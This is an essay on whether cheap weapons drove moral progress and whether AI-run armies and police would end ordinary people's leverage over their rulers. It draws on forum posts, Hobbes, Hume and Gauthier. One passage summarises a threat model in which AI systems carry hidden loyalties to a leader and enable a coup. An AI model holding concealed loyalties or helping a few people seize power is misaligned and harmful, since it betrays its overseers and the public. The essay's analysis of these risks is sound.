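# Whether the spread of weapons drives moral progress, and what automated force would change

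## The claim, its versions and the words it uses

According to the coercion claim, moral progress, including the end of slavery, the spread of the vote and the growth of rights, happened largely because weapons such as the rifle let ordinary people threaten their rulers or made rulers need them as soldiers. Most histories of these changes also include religion, moral argument and rising wealth as causes, and the dispute is over how much each contributed. Several writers have revived the claim because drones and AI could let a government fight and police with machines, so that it would no longer depend on large numbers of willing people.

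The bluntest statement of the claim that the spread of weapons drives moral progress comes from a comment on a forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The post imagines the American and Chinese governments keeping the most dangerous AI to themselves, and suggests that most people might still live well, since a ruler with enormous wealth and only a little generosity could easily pay for it. The commenter disagrees, arguing that the powerful exploited the masses whenever they could do so with impunity, and that the masses began to count in politics only when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. In the commenter's view, democracy rests on the masses' "threat-value", and their economic value would not have been enough, because a slave can dig up diamonds and still be a slave. This view holds that the spread of offensive power in particular,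 the ability to hurt someone stronger, is what matters, though advocates of defensive technology dispute that.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an April 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a more careful version, in which military technology is one of three standard explanations for why democracies, minor players for most of recorded history, came to dominate its last few centuries. The military explanation is that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, and gunpowder then gave the advantage back to the side with more soldiers. The second is that democracies can raise higher taxes, partly because people pay more willingly for a state they regard as their own. The third is that transfers of power in democracies tend not to cause civil wars, since a movement strong enough to have a chance of winning by force usually has a chance of winning an election.

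The succession story depends on weapons more than it seems to. An election can substitute for a war only while the number of people on each side gives a fair idea of who would win the war. If machines do the fighting, a majority could have the votes but no military prospects, and whoever owned the machines would have less reason to accept the result. The essay raises a similar concern, that robot soldiers may follow orders human soldiers would balk at and that a state's capacity to make weapons may no longer depend on its popularity. Noah Smith had made a similar prediction in 2014, in *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen*. He expected "People Power" to become obsolete once robot armies cost less than human infantry for the same effect, and he thought the resulting tyranny would be sturdier than Stalin's or Mao's because no shift in public opinion could threaten it.

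A label for the claim, "the moral arc of the gun", plays on Martin Luther King's much-quoted line that "the arc of the moral universe is long, but it bends toward justice". The online magazine Seen & Unseen traces the idea to Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister from Massachusetts, who put it at greater length in an 1850s sermon called "Of Justice and the Conscience". Parker admitted that he could see only a short stretch of the arc and could not work out its curve from experience; for the rest he trusted his conscience. Neither man named a material force that bends the arc. In the coercion claim, cheap weapons are that force. This removes the reassurance, because weapons that only a few people can control might reverse the arc's direction.

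### Moral progress and coercive means

For this claim, moral progress means a lasting improvement in how people are treated, or in the norms and beliefs about how they ought to be treated. A concession that a ruler withdraws once the crowd has dispersed does not count, because it does not last.

*Is progress inevitable?*, another LessWrong essay, gives a fairly standard list of examples. Over two centuries most societies abolished serfdom and slavery, democracy spread, and most women and children came to live free from violence. In 1512, by contrast, people widely practised and accepted public torture, marital rape and slavery. The list mixes changes in law, conduct and belief, and one can change without the others. A legislature can ban something that people go on doing for decades. Police can deter a man from beating his wife while he still thinks he has every right to. The essay also mentions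 "moral circle expansion", a phrase it credits to the philosopher Peter Singer. This is mainly a change of belief, in which people come to think that the interests of more and more others count.

Threats most directly affect law and conduct. A king can sign a charter out of fear, and an overseer can put down the whip because he might get shot, without either man changing his mind. To explain a change in belief, a defender of the coercion claim has to add a step. Perhaps people come to approve of arrangements they grew up under, or to respect those they cannot safely abuse. Both are plausible, but they are separate psychological claims that need their own evidence, and neither forum statement contains any.

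Coercive means are weapons, and the people or machines that use them, with which one party can harm or compel another. Examples include a regiment, a police force, a swarm of armed drones and a rifle in a farmhouse. Strikes and boycotts can hurt a ruler badly, but they don't count because their leverage is economic. The distinction matters because almost every successful movement gains some kind of hold over its opponents, and if any hold counted as coercion, the claim would be true by definition.

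"Spread" also needs a definition. The claim is about coercive means spreading from rulers to the people they rule, which can fail to happen even when those means spread among states. The commenter who wrote of threat-value gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect a weak state from a much stronger one. Coercive means are therefore less concentrated among states than they were, but ordinary North Koreans have nothing comparable with which to threaten their own government.

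### Owning a gun, serving in an army, being able to do harm

People who argue about guns and freedom often conflate civilian gun ownership, military service by ordinary citizens, and the ability of the governed to harm their rulers. Any one of these can exist without the others.

The version of the claim familiar from American politics is about civilian ownership of weapons. The novelist David Brin, invoking Jefferson, argued in a blog essay (Brin 2007) that even a remote possibility of armed rebellion changes the relation between a government and its people, though he thought a revolt implausible. *Should Liberals Start Arming Themselves?* (Last 2026) makes a more everyday version of the point. Last reads recent American history as showing that police behave more professionally towards citizens who are armed and organized, so people who resist a hostile federal agency get more legal protection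 if they are physically dangerous. He also gives what he considers the best reply, that the resistance he has in mind is, like the civil rights movement, a fundamentally Christian struggle and not a contest of power. Because his claim is about citizens who are both armed and organized, it is hard to tell from it how much the guns alone contribute.

Military service gives people another kind of leverage. A soldier can ask for something in return for his service because the ruler needs him, even if he owns no weapon and has no thought of revolt. One commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that Athens became democratic because its naval power depended on the trireme, a warship that needed skilled rowers, mostly men of the middle and lower classes. Another commenter credits the city's elite heavy infantry and rejects the idea that numbers alone bring democracy, because untrained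 peasants are interchangeable and can demand little. In this account, liberty comes when the best fighters form a class large enough that only a vote can settle what it wants, and rich and organized enough to insist on getting it. In both accounts, a fighter's leverage depends on how hard he is to replace, so a conscript whom the state can easily replace has little bargaining power even though he is armed.

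The broadest of these ideas is the ability of the governed to harm their rulers, which does not depend on every household owning a gun. Walter (2026), in *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, points out that most American technical expertise is outside the Pentagon, in universities, startups and individual people. Ukraine has held off a far larger enemy with cheap drones, software and quick innovation. Walter's first thought was that citizens fighting an oppressive regime might now have a similar advantage, though she almost didn't publish the article because it was too dark.

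Private ownership does not guarantee this ability either. A government with aircraft and armour can tolerate widespread rifle ownership if its crews will fire on the owners. Brin's own argument relies on the chance that they won't. He expected that American soldiers might mutiny if ordered to drop cluster bombs on whole neighbourhoods. Such a mutiny is an example of refusal, which means soldiers, police or officials declining to carry out an order. Refusal protects even people who have no weapons. Some of the protection that writers credit to privately owned guns may come from refusal, and an army of machines could remove that protection without confiscating any guns.

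### The argument step by step

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Weapons technology shapes who can coerce whom.
2. Those who can coerce, or whose armed service rulers need, win concessions.
3. These concessions make up most of moral progress.
4. AI will take this leverage away from most people.
5. So moral progress will stall or reverse.

Few people deny that weapons technology affects who can coerce whom, but it is hard to tell whom a given weapon favours. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* treats the war in Ukraine as a demonstration of what happens when drones face riflemen. One of its readers replies that drones and riflemen fight side by side in both armies, and that drones have made expensive armour matter less while leaving infantry as important as ever. Since observers disagree about whom the main new weapon favours even in a war still in progress,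 confident claims about the political effects of older weapons, such as the crossbow, deserve some suspicion.

Leverage does not guarantee concessions. Rulers who face dangerous subjects can give way, but they can also disarm them, buy off their leaders or attack first. Anyone making the argument has to explain when giving way is the better choice for the ruler, and why the concession survives after the danger has passed.

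The premise that such concessions make up most of moral progress is the boldest of the four, and the forum statements do little to support it. Both are about democracy, and neither includes an argument that the same mechanism explains the decline of torture or the better treatment of children, who have never been able to threaten anyone. A defender could answer that armed citizens won the vote and that the other improvements followed from it. That is reasonable, but it makes weapons an indirect cause of most moral progress and leaves room for many other causes in between.

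*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, gives the premise some detail. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, and AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. The report finds the risk real even in established democracies. The most persistent objection comes from a commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, who argues that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the owner is prepared to kill or expel the inhabitants, and that rulers would therefore still need legitimacy. This objection assumes that rulers would be unwilling to go that far, but the other side fears a ruler who is willing to kill on that scale.

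Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The second premise is that leverage is *enough* to win concessions, which leaves open whether people could also win them without it. If they could, losing leverage need not stop progress. The conclusion that progress will stall follows only if leverage is *necessary* for new gains. The conclusion that it will reverse also requires leverage to be necessary for keeping old ones. That is a further assumption, since courts, habits and convictions might preserve a right long after the threat that won it has gone.

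Goldstein and Salib (2026) take roughly that position in *Liberalism Forever*. They defend liberalism, meaning market economies under democratic government, as the best approach to the far future. They think that writers who foresee permanent disempowerment underestimate the institutional dynamics that carried liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis. If those societies came through partly because rulers needed soldiers and workers, their record is weaker evidence about a future without that need. The generosity of the powerful is another possible substitute for leverage, and it is the main point of dispute in the forum exchange on concentrated power. The post's author thought it would be enough for the very rich to have a small preference for other people's welfare. The commenter replied that people also have an urge to lord it over others, often a stronger one, and that nobody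 would be able to leave.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

The coercion claim has three versions, and how much of this anyone has to accept depends on which one is at issue. The strong version is that the spread of coercive means is the main cause of moral progress. The moderate version is that it is a necessary condition, and the weak version is that it is one cause among several. The comment about threat-value contains both the strong and moderate versions, at least for democracy. The strong version appears in the claim that democracy exists basically because of the threat posed by the masses, and the moderate version in the claim that keeping that threat is the only way to avoid subjugation. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, with its three stories, is committed only to the weak version about the past.

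If the strong version is true, moral change should follow changes in weapons and armies. Large gains should come after coercive means spread and be larger where they spread further, and rights should shrink when force becomes concentrated again. Groups that never acquired any leverage should gain late or hardly at all. Wealth, literacy and religion should explain rather little once the distribution of force is known. A sceptical reader of the *Rifleman* essay asks why democracy didn't follow when longbows, pikes and gunpowder began challenging mounted cavalry in about 1200 and had convincingly beaten it by about 1500. A defender can reply that the decisive change came later, with firearms cheap enough to equip a whole people. That may be right, but the defender has to say in advance which weapon matters and how long its effects take, because the claim could fit any history if it allowed any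 delay.

Timing also matters because the influence could run the other way. The same essay allows that Rome's political system may partly explain its superior arms, and it argues that among modern great powers only systems with wide popular belief behind them can afford a competitive arsenal. If so, free countries would have strong citizen armies because they are free, and the two would be correlated just as the strong version requires.

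The moderate version makes a weaker claim, that the spread of weapons is necessary for lasting moral gains but may not be sufficient. A country full of rifles and without rights is consistent with this, since other necessary conditions may be missing. A lasting gain in a society where force stayed in a few hands throughout would count against it. Testing the claim also depends on who must hold the weapons. If the people who benefit must themselves be dangerous, every gain made by children counts against the moderate version. If it is enough that somebody in the society is dangerous, such gains are compatible with it, but so is almost everything that has happened in a country with a mass army, which makes the version very difficult to test.

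The weak version is true if fear of revolt or the need for soldiers brought about some important reforms sooner or made them larger. Letters and debates in which rulers give those reasons would be good evidence for it. It can be true even if many other reforms had nothing to do with weapons. It is easily the most defensible of the three versions, but it gives the least support to the gloomiest forecasts about AI. Someone who accepts only the weak version can still think that robot soldiers would remove a safeguard. How bad that would be depends on how well the other causes of moral progress work without it.

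## Whether a right won by threat is moral progress

A ruler who grants a right only because he is afraid has not obviously acted morally, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the result is still moral. In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, takes a cynical view. He tells Socrates that in every state justice is the advantage of the established government, and since governments hold power, justice is the advantage of the stronger.

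Socrates gets Thrasymachus to admit that rulers make mistakes. A ruler who misjudges his own interests will order something that harms him, and subjects who obey will then act justly by doing what is bad for the stronger. A bystander, Cleitophon, avoids this problem by defining justice as whatever the stronger *believes* to be in his interest. Thrasymachus rejects this and says that a ruler who errs is not, at that moment, a ruler in the strict sense, just as a doctor who blunders is not acting as a doctor. Socrates replies that a doctor in the strict sense works for the good of the patient, so a ruler in the strict sense must work for the good of the ruled. Thrasymachus answers that Socrates can't tell a shepherd from a sheep. Shepherds, he says, fatten their flocks for their masters' benefit and their own, and rulers think of their subjects in the same way.

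Thrasymachus's shepherd describes how rulers behave more convincingly than Socrates's doctor does. Socrates describes what ruling would be if it were a craft like medicine, and plenty of rulers have never practised that craft. But Thrasymachus's formula, that justice is the interest of the stronger, could be either a description or a definition. As a description, it means that the rules people call just tend to serve whoever has power. A defender of the coercion claim can accept that, and add that when weapons spread, the many become the stronger party and the rules start to serve them. As a definition, it means that justice is nothing more than the interest of the strong. This is a problem for the defender, because the end of slavery would then be only a change in who was strong, and nobody could call it an improvement. Anyone who thinks that weapons drive moral progress therefore needs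 a standard of better and worse that does not come from weapons.

### Equality of strength

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the fact that people can kill their rulers. Chapter 13 opens with the claim that nature has made people roughly equal. On bodily strength, his evidence is that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. This makes people equal in how much they have to fear from one another, which has nothing to do with equal worth.

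The equality makes things worse at first. Two people who want the same thing each think they have a decent chance of getting it, so they become enemies, and since neither trusts the other, it makes sense to strike first. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, the result is a war of every man against every man, in which nothing is unjust. The way out, described in Chapter 14, is that each person should give up his right to everything and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. He should do this only if others do the same, because someone who did it alone would make himself prey.

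Much of the coercion claim is already in Hobbes, since people who can hurt each other have a reason to offer each other equal terms. But the equality he describes does not depend on any particular weapon, because a knife is enough to kill a sleeping man. It must therefore have held in ancient Egypt as much as in modern France, and it cannot by itself explain why equal terms came so late and to so few. A defender of the coercion claim has to add that something later made it easier to band together, or to kill a man who has guards. Hobbes's own conclusion was also not a liberal one. His frightened people hand their power to a sovereign whom they must then obey in almost everything, and they keep little more than the right to resist anyone who comes to kill, wound or imprison them.

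Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asks what would happen if the equality failed. He changes one circumstance of human life at a time and asks whether justice would still be useful. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about others as much as about himself, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive, and we don't blame them. Hume concludes that justice binds nobody in such conditions because it is useless.

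He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist and could never make us feel their resentment, whatever we did. Hume thinks that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice, and they would have no rights or property against us. They would keep their belongings by our permission, and only our compassion would restrain us. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, stresses that these creatures can obey, hand over possessions and resent their inferior status. But they cannot make that resentment matter to their masters, so they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

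Hume's own examples complicate what looks like the coercion claim in its purest form. He says the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the two stood in the same relation as people and animals, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that Europeans were mistaken, but he does not say whether they misjudged how weak the Indians were or what they owed them. He also says that men acting together are strong enough in every country to keep women in something like slavery, yet women commonly break up this "confederacy" through charm and social skill and come to share in all the rights of society. The remark is patronising, but it describes a group gaining rights without being able to win a fight.

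Hume explains the widening of justice by convenience, not force. Rules that began within a family spread to a society of several families, and then to dealings between societies, as people discover that dealing with each other is convenient. Trade would spread these rules at least as well as war. So although Hume thinks total weakness is enough to put someone outside justice, he allows people to come within it by being useful or loved as well as by being dangerous.

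His distinction between humanity and justice does explain why people want more than kindness. A compassionate master may treat his slaves well for thirty years and then die, leaving them to a cruel son. Their good treatment depended on one man's temper. A right is supposed to hold even when the powerful are unkind, and being able to make them regret breaking it is one way to get that security.

### Gauthier's bargain

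The philosopher David Gauthier developed this line of thought into a theory of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He began by observing that when people each pursue their own interest directly, they often all end up worse off than they need to be. Two farmers who steal from each other at night would both do better if neither stole, but each gains by stealing whether or not the other does. Gauthier treats morality as the constraints that rational people would agree to in order to escape such situations. These people need not care about one another, and they know who they are and what they own, unlike the parties in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, who choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

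The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains how the bargain works. Each party compares what he would be giving up with what the others would be giving up. Write *u*₀ for what he gets if there is no agreement, *u*max for the most he could hope to get from one, and *u* for what a proposed agreement would actually give him. His relative concession is then

(*u*max − *u*) / (*u*max − *u*₀).

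A bargainer's relative concession is 0 if he gets everything he could ask for and 1 if he gains nothing by cooperating. Gauthier's rule, "minimax relative concession", picks the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. In 2013 he stopped describing bargainers as maximizing their own returns and wrote instead of cooperators who don't want to leave mutual benefits unclaimed. His new rule takes the fraction of the possible gain that each party receives and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. That fraction is one minus the relative concession, so both rules choose the same agreement if they start from the same point.

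The outcome depends heavily on where the parties start. Suppose that a landowner and a labourer can each grow 20 sacks of grain alone, or 100 by working together, and that each simply wants more grain. Starting from 20 each, either could claim at most 80, and the rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose that the landowner has armed men, and that without a deal he would take 15 of the labourer's sacks. They start from 35 and 5, their highest claims are 95 and 65, and the same rule gives the landowner 65 and the labourer 35. The procedure is as even-handed as before, but the landowner gets 15 more sacks, the same number he threatened to take. Lehning makes the general point in *Right Constraints?* that bargaining passes on any unfairness in the initial position to the outcome.

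Gauthier knew this. The economist James Buchanan had proposed starting the bargain from where people would end up without cooperation, and the game theorist John Harsanyi from the "threat point", where the parties would stand if they carried out their threats. Gauthier rejected both. His bargain starts from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, a condition he called the proviso and adapted from John Locke by way of Robert Nozick. Part of the reason is practical, since people have little cause to keep to terms that someone extorted from them. Without such a condition, the bargain would follow the principle Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

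The most developed theory of morality as a bargain therefore leaves threats out of the bargain, but it does not condemn every right won by threat. If the labourer has a rifle and the landowner's men no longer dare to take his 15 sacks, the bargain returns to 20 sacks each at the start and 50 each at the end. His threat has only cancelled an advantage that the proviso never allowed. If he then uses the rifle to take 15 of the landowner's sacks, he is doing what the landowner did. By this standard, a threat can bring about a moral improvement if it ends existing coercion, as in most slave revolts, but not if it begins new coercion.

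But it is unclear whether Gauthier can assume the proviso. Contractarians like him want to derive morality from agreement among self-interested people. If they need a rule against coercion before the bargaining begins, they have assumed some of the morality they set out to derive. Gauthier answers that rational people will accept the proviso to the extent that they expect to gain from cooperating. This protects the labourer from the landowner only as long as the landowner needs his work.

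### People with nothing to bargain with

Infants, people with the most severe disabilities and animals can neither add much to what others produce nor threaten to disrupt it. A theory that bases moral standing on bargaining seems to leave them out, which critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find unacceptable. Kittay adds that the bargainers will tend to underestimate the needs of caregivers.

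The version of the objection that says infants cannot sign a contract is easy to answer because, as Eggers points out, modern contractarians have in mind a purely hypothetical agreement. This answer covers people who cannot consent, but it leaves the harder problem of people who have nothing to offer. Most infants will eventually have something to offer, but an infant with a fatal illness will not.

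The replies on disability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are more ambitious. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people already contribute, or could with rehabilitation or some accommodation, so others gain by including them. For the rest he proposes a mutually advantageous insurance scheme. But Gauthier's bargainers know their own condition, and the healthy ones would not agree to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Equal premiums make sense to people who don't know whether they are healthy. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that trust makes cooperation easier to enforce, and that people who rely on care can help build trust by putting aside their fear of neglect. This argument is ingenious, but it would require the most vulnerable people to earn their protection by trusting those who might neglect them.

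Andrew Cohen suggests that animals can gain moral standing indirectly, through contracts between people. Suppose Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she recognises that his dog Rosko has moral standing of his own. If Jane later hurts Rosko, she has wronged the dog as well as Bob. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) goes further and argues that contractarianism can support equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals. Julia Tanner worries that animals' protection then depends on what the people making contracts happen to care about, so they might protect dogs but not pigs.

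Cohen's device resembles the looser reading of the moderate coercion claim, under which someone in a society must be dangerous, but not necessarily the people who benefit. Rosko is safe because Bob has something Jane wants. The bargain doesn't explain why Bob cares about Rosko. Leverage can determine whose affections count without creating those affections, so even a defender who accepts this device needs another source of concern for the powerless.

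### Cause, justification and motive

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks separately how people came to establish the rules of justice and why we think it virtuous to follow them. He answers that people established the rules out of self-interest, and that we approve of following them out of sympathy with the public interest. For a right won by threat, it helps to separate what caused the norm to spread, what justifies it, and what motivates people to keep it.

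A planter might free his slaves only because rebels burned down the next plantation the week before. Fear caused the emancipation, but the harm slavery was doing to the people he held justifies it, and would have done so even if the neighbouring slaves had not rebelled. Fear is also his only motive for leaving the freed people alone, so if a garrison arrives he may well try to get them back.

The planter is no better a man than he was before, but the people he freed are far better off. If their freedom lasts, it counts as moral progress whatever he thinks about it. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer defends a view of this kind, that moral progress takes place more in institutions than in individual minds. A court that enforces the emancipation does more for the freed people than the planter's change of heart would, because he might later change his mind again.

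Sixty years later the planter's granddaughter sincerely believes that slavery is wrong. She would refuse a slave, and she is ashamed of where the family's money came from. She holds this belief partly because she grew up in a country without slaves, which the burning of the plantation helped bring about. The justification for the belief has not changed. Although the right was won through fear, she upholds it entirely out of conviction.

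It is harder to say how much her conviction would withstand. She could never have profited from owning anyone, whereas her grandfather could have, and his generation found plenty of reasons to think it acceptable. Hobbes would not have expected much of her, because he thought promises bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them. Gauthier was more hopeful, and his last chapter describes a "liberal individual" whose character forms through living on fair terms with others.

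Nicholas Southwood has raised a related objection to contractarian morality, that it explains the wrong feelings. Someone who breaks a rule of enlightened self-interest has reason to be angry at his own stupidity, but no reason to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that concern for others enters Gauthier's theory through the proviso and the bargaining rule. That helps explain what the rules contain more than how people feel about them. If the planter tried to recapture his slaves and lost his house in the attempt, he would feel like a fool, but his granddaughter, if she did the same, would feel guilty for having tried. A theory of bargaining doesn't explain how a family's attitude changes from his to hers.

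### Whether a history of force discredits the belief

If the planters had crushed the revolt, the granddaughter might have grown up believing just as sincerely that slavery was natural. A debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from, starts from this possibility. She believes what the winners taught, and they would have taught it whether or not it was true, because they won by numbers and weapons. A belief formed in a way that has nothing to do with its truth isn't knowledge, so she has no reason to trust hers unless she has separate grounds for it.

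Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, rejects debunking arguments but states them fairly. Someone who learned that a capricious hypnotist had implanted their moral beliefs ought to stop relying on them. In practice, debunkers explain moral beliefs by emotion, culture or evolution. The appeal to past power is a version of the cultural explanation that also explains how the culture came to prevail. Huemer notes that debunking arguments could show only that we are badly placed to discover moral truths, not that there are none.

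A careful debunker claims only that the believer had no good grounds for a belief, not that the belief is false. The common reply that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief false because of its origin, therefore does little to answer it. A boy may learn his multiplication tables only because his teacher beats him, and seven times eight is still fifty-six, but the debunker can accept that. The boy can answer better by counting out seven rows of eight pebbles, which gives him good grounds for the belief however he first acquired it.

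The granddaughter could try something similar by pointing out that slavery causes terrible suffering, that the enslaved had done nothing to deserve it, and that no slaveholder would have accepted it for himself. The debunker will ask where she learned that suffering matters or that similar cases should be treated alike. If she learned it from the same upbringing, she is using one part of what the winners taught to support another. Huemer agrees with the debunker that a reason to trust your culture's morality has to be independent of the morality it gave you.

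The demand is less damaging here than it looks, because these premises did not come from the winners. Slaveholders thought their own suffering mattered and would have fought anyone who tried to enslave them. The enslaved, who had won nothing, thought the same about themselves. Sauer argues that there is strong evidence of moral agreement across cultures and periods, including shared basic evaluative dispositions. If both sides in a war accept a premise, the outcome of the war cannot explain why the survivors accept it. A debunker can still say that evolution gave everybody the premise, but that is a different argument, which does not depend on who had the rifles.

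The argument from power also works only if past power explains more or less everything people now believe. Someone who holds only the weak version of the coercion claim, that force is one cause among several, does not accept that premise. A debunker who does accept it must also apply it to the slaveholders' beliefs, since they too grew up among the winners of earlier wars. The argument is then at most a reason to doubt both sides, and gives nobody a reason to return to the slaveholders' view.

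Huemer's own case for trusting liberal beliefs relies on convergence. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He points out that the European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, that most of the world has abolished torture, that slavery is now illegal in every country, and that no country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards. He argues that evolution is too slow to explain these changes, and that cultural explanations would need large coincidences, with many separate cultures happening to move the same way. He thinks they did so because liberal values are objectively correct and people gradually came to see it. He doesn't claim that most moral beliefs are knowledge, and he allows that a society may need centuries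 to acquire a little moral knowledge.

Nathan Cofnas replied with a historical explanation of moral convergence that does not rely on coincidence, which Arvan (2021) sets out in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. Early human groups, like chimpanzee communities, were ruled by dominant males. Several hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew them and established equality, at least among adult men. Farming brought hierarchy back, as militaristic societies wiped out or absorbed more equal ones. The people at the bottom disliked being abused, so they resisted and demanded better treatment. As societies became more liberal, living conditions encouraged empathy and a distaste for violence, which made them more liberal still. On his account, cultures converge because every hierarchy has people at the bottom. Neither their self-interest nor anyone's empathy is a means of detecting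 objective moral truth, so the convergence is not evidence for or against the existence of such truth.

Arvan thinks this defeats Huemer's argument if moral facts are independent of what anybody wants. But he also considers the view, which he finds in Hobbes and Gauthier, that moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest. On that view, resistance by the oppressed helps societies find out what morality requires, because rulers learn from it that oppression does not serve their interests in the long run. He cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who similarly argues that repressive moral systems tend to cause the unrest that undermines them.

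This is probably the philosophical view that best supports the coercion claim, since rulers could learn the truth from a credible threat. Its weakness is the assumption that oppression stops benefiting the oppressors in the long run. That happens when the oppressed can do them enough harm, which Hume's helpless creatures never can. Their masters would have nothing to learn and, on this view, might be making no moral mistake, though most people would say they were making a terrible one.

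### Drift or direction

Convergence may also be an illusion. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a "Random Walk Theory", on which a culture's values shift by chance and people approve of wherever their own culture has ended up. To illustrate, Schwitzgebel scores a culture's values on 26 dimensions from −1 to +1, so that one society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. He contrasts this theory with an "Arc of History Theory", on which values move slowly and unevenly towards the correct ones.

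A random walk can look like progress. Suppose a value moves up or down at random by 0.1 each century, and ignore the limits of the scale. Its typical distance from today's value grows with the square root of the time: about 0.1 one century ago, 0.2 four centuries ago and 0.3 nine centuries ago. A historian who judges the past by today's values will therefore find, on average, that people were more wrong the further back she looks, wherever the walk ended.

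To tell the theories apart, Schwitzgebel proposes a survey of moral values across many cultures and, ideally, many centuries. If there is an arc, cultures that start near the correct value should stay close to it, and those that start far away should approach it, with setbacks. If there is only drift, no value should be especially hard to leave, and trends in one place should run opposite to trends in another. He hopes there is an arc but worries that this hope is self-congratulation.

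Even a clear trend would not show whether truth or force caused it, because the coercion claim also predicts a steady trend while weapons keep spreading, which would look the same as magnetism. Telling the two apart would require cases in which force became more concentrated while books, schools and churches carried on as before. The coercion claim predicts a reversal in those cases, and Huemer's explanation does not.

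Other critics of Huemer doubt that the trend supports his conclusion. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) agrees that values have shifted in a broadly liberal direction but argues that the history makes better sense if there are no mind-independent moral truths. Sauer denies that there was any convergence to explain, because he thinks cultures never disagreed as deeply as the argument requires.

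Sauer nevertheless believes that moral history has a direction, though not a destination. He thinks social change is biased towards improvement because the ways each generation passes on its norms tend to favour better ones. He lists new moral insights, social movements, technology and the growth of societies among the forces behind this, and he thinks that institutions store the gains. He opens the book with a passage from Ralph Waldo Emerson, who held that abuses provoke their own checks: "If the government is cruel, the governor's life is not safe." That check is a threat of violence. Sauer's theory includes several other forces for improvement, so a society could keep improving even if the governor were perfectly safe, provided its institutions preserved earlier gains, which Sauer does not guarantee.

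## How the cost of weapons may decide who rules

The coercion claim starts from the premise that weapons technology shapes who can coerce whom, and most versions of that premise are about price. If the best weapon available costs more than a farmer earns in several years, only a few people will own one, and everyone else will have to obey them. If the farmer can afford the weapon and learn to use it in a few weeks, he and his neighbours may be able to fight off anyone their landlord sends.

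Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, built a theory of government on this idea in *Tragedy and Hope* (1966) and in *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, published after his death. He contrasted amateur weapons, which are cheap and easy to use, with specialist weapons, which are expensive or need long training. He argued that when specialist weapons win battles, a minority can make the majority obey, and government tends to be authoritarian. Democracy becomes possible when amateur weapons are as good as any, because the majority can then make the minority give way. His main examples were the medieval knight and the cheap firearms of the nineteenth century. George Orwell had made much the same point in a 1945 newspaper essay, "You and the Atomic Bomb", which classed tanks and bombers as tyrannical weapons and rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones.

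Quigley's two tests can give different results. A longbow was cheap but took years of practice to use well, while a crossbow cost more but took far less training. It is hard to tell from the definitions alone which was the amateur's weapon, and a historian who already knows how a period turned out can easily choose whichever test fits.

### A ruler with 100 men

Suppose a ruler has 100 men and faces 1,000 commoners, and the stronger side always wins. If each of his men is an armoured horseman worth 15 commoners, the ruler wins by 1,500 to 1,000, even if every commoner fights. If everyone on both sides has a musket and is worth the same, the ruler loses by 100 to 1,000 when every commoner fights, and wins only if fewer than 100 do.

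More generally, if each of the ruler's men is worth *w* commoners in a fight and *n* commoners revolt, the ruler wins whenever 100*w* is greater than *n*. Against the horsemen, the commoners would need more than 1,500 people, more than they have. Against the muskets, they need just over 100, about one in ten. Muskets make a successful revolt possible, but only if someone can organize that tenth.

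Commoners gain nothing from better weapons unless they can coordinate, which is harder for them than for the ruler. His men live in one place, draw pay and march when he tells them to. If the commoners live in 20 villages of 50, he can march 100 men into one village after another and defeat all 1,000 people without ever facing more than 50 at once. Each villager also has to decide whether to join a revolt before he knows who else will, and the ruler can easily hang the first few who do.

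Simple addition probably understates the value of numbers once people have guns. In a sword fight, only a few people can reach the same opponent at once, so a battle is roughly a series of duels, and an army's strength is roughly each man's strength multiplied by the number of men. With guns, everyone in range can shoot at the same time. The larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester showed during the First World War that under these conditions an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If the ruler's 100 men were each 15 times as effective with a gun as a commoner, their strength would be 15 × 100², or 150,000. The strength of 1,000 commoners would be 1,000², or 1,000,000, and 388 of them would be enough to win. Walls, cannon and panic make the calculation less accurate, but it suggests why firearms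 might favour the many if they fight in the same place.

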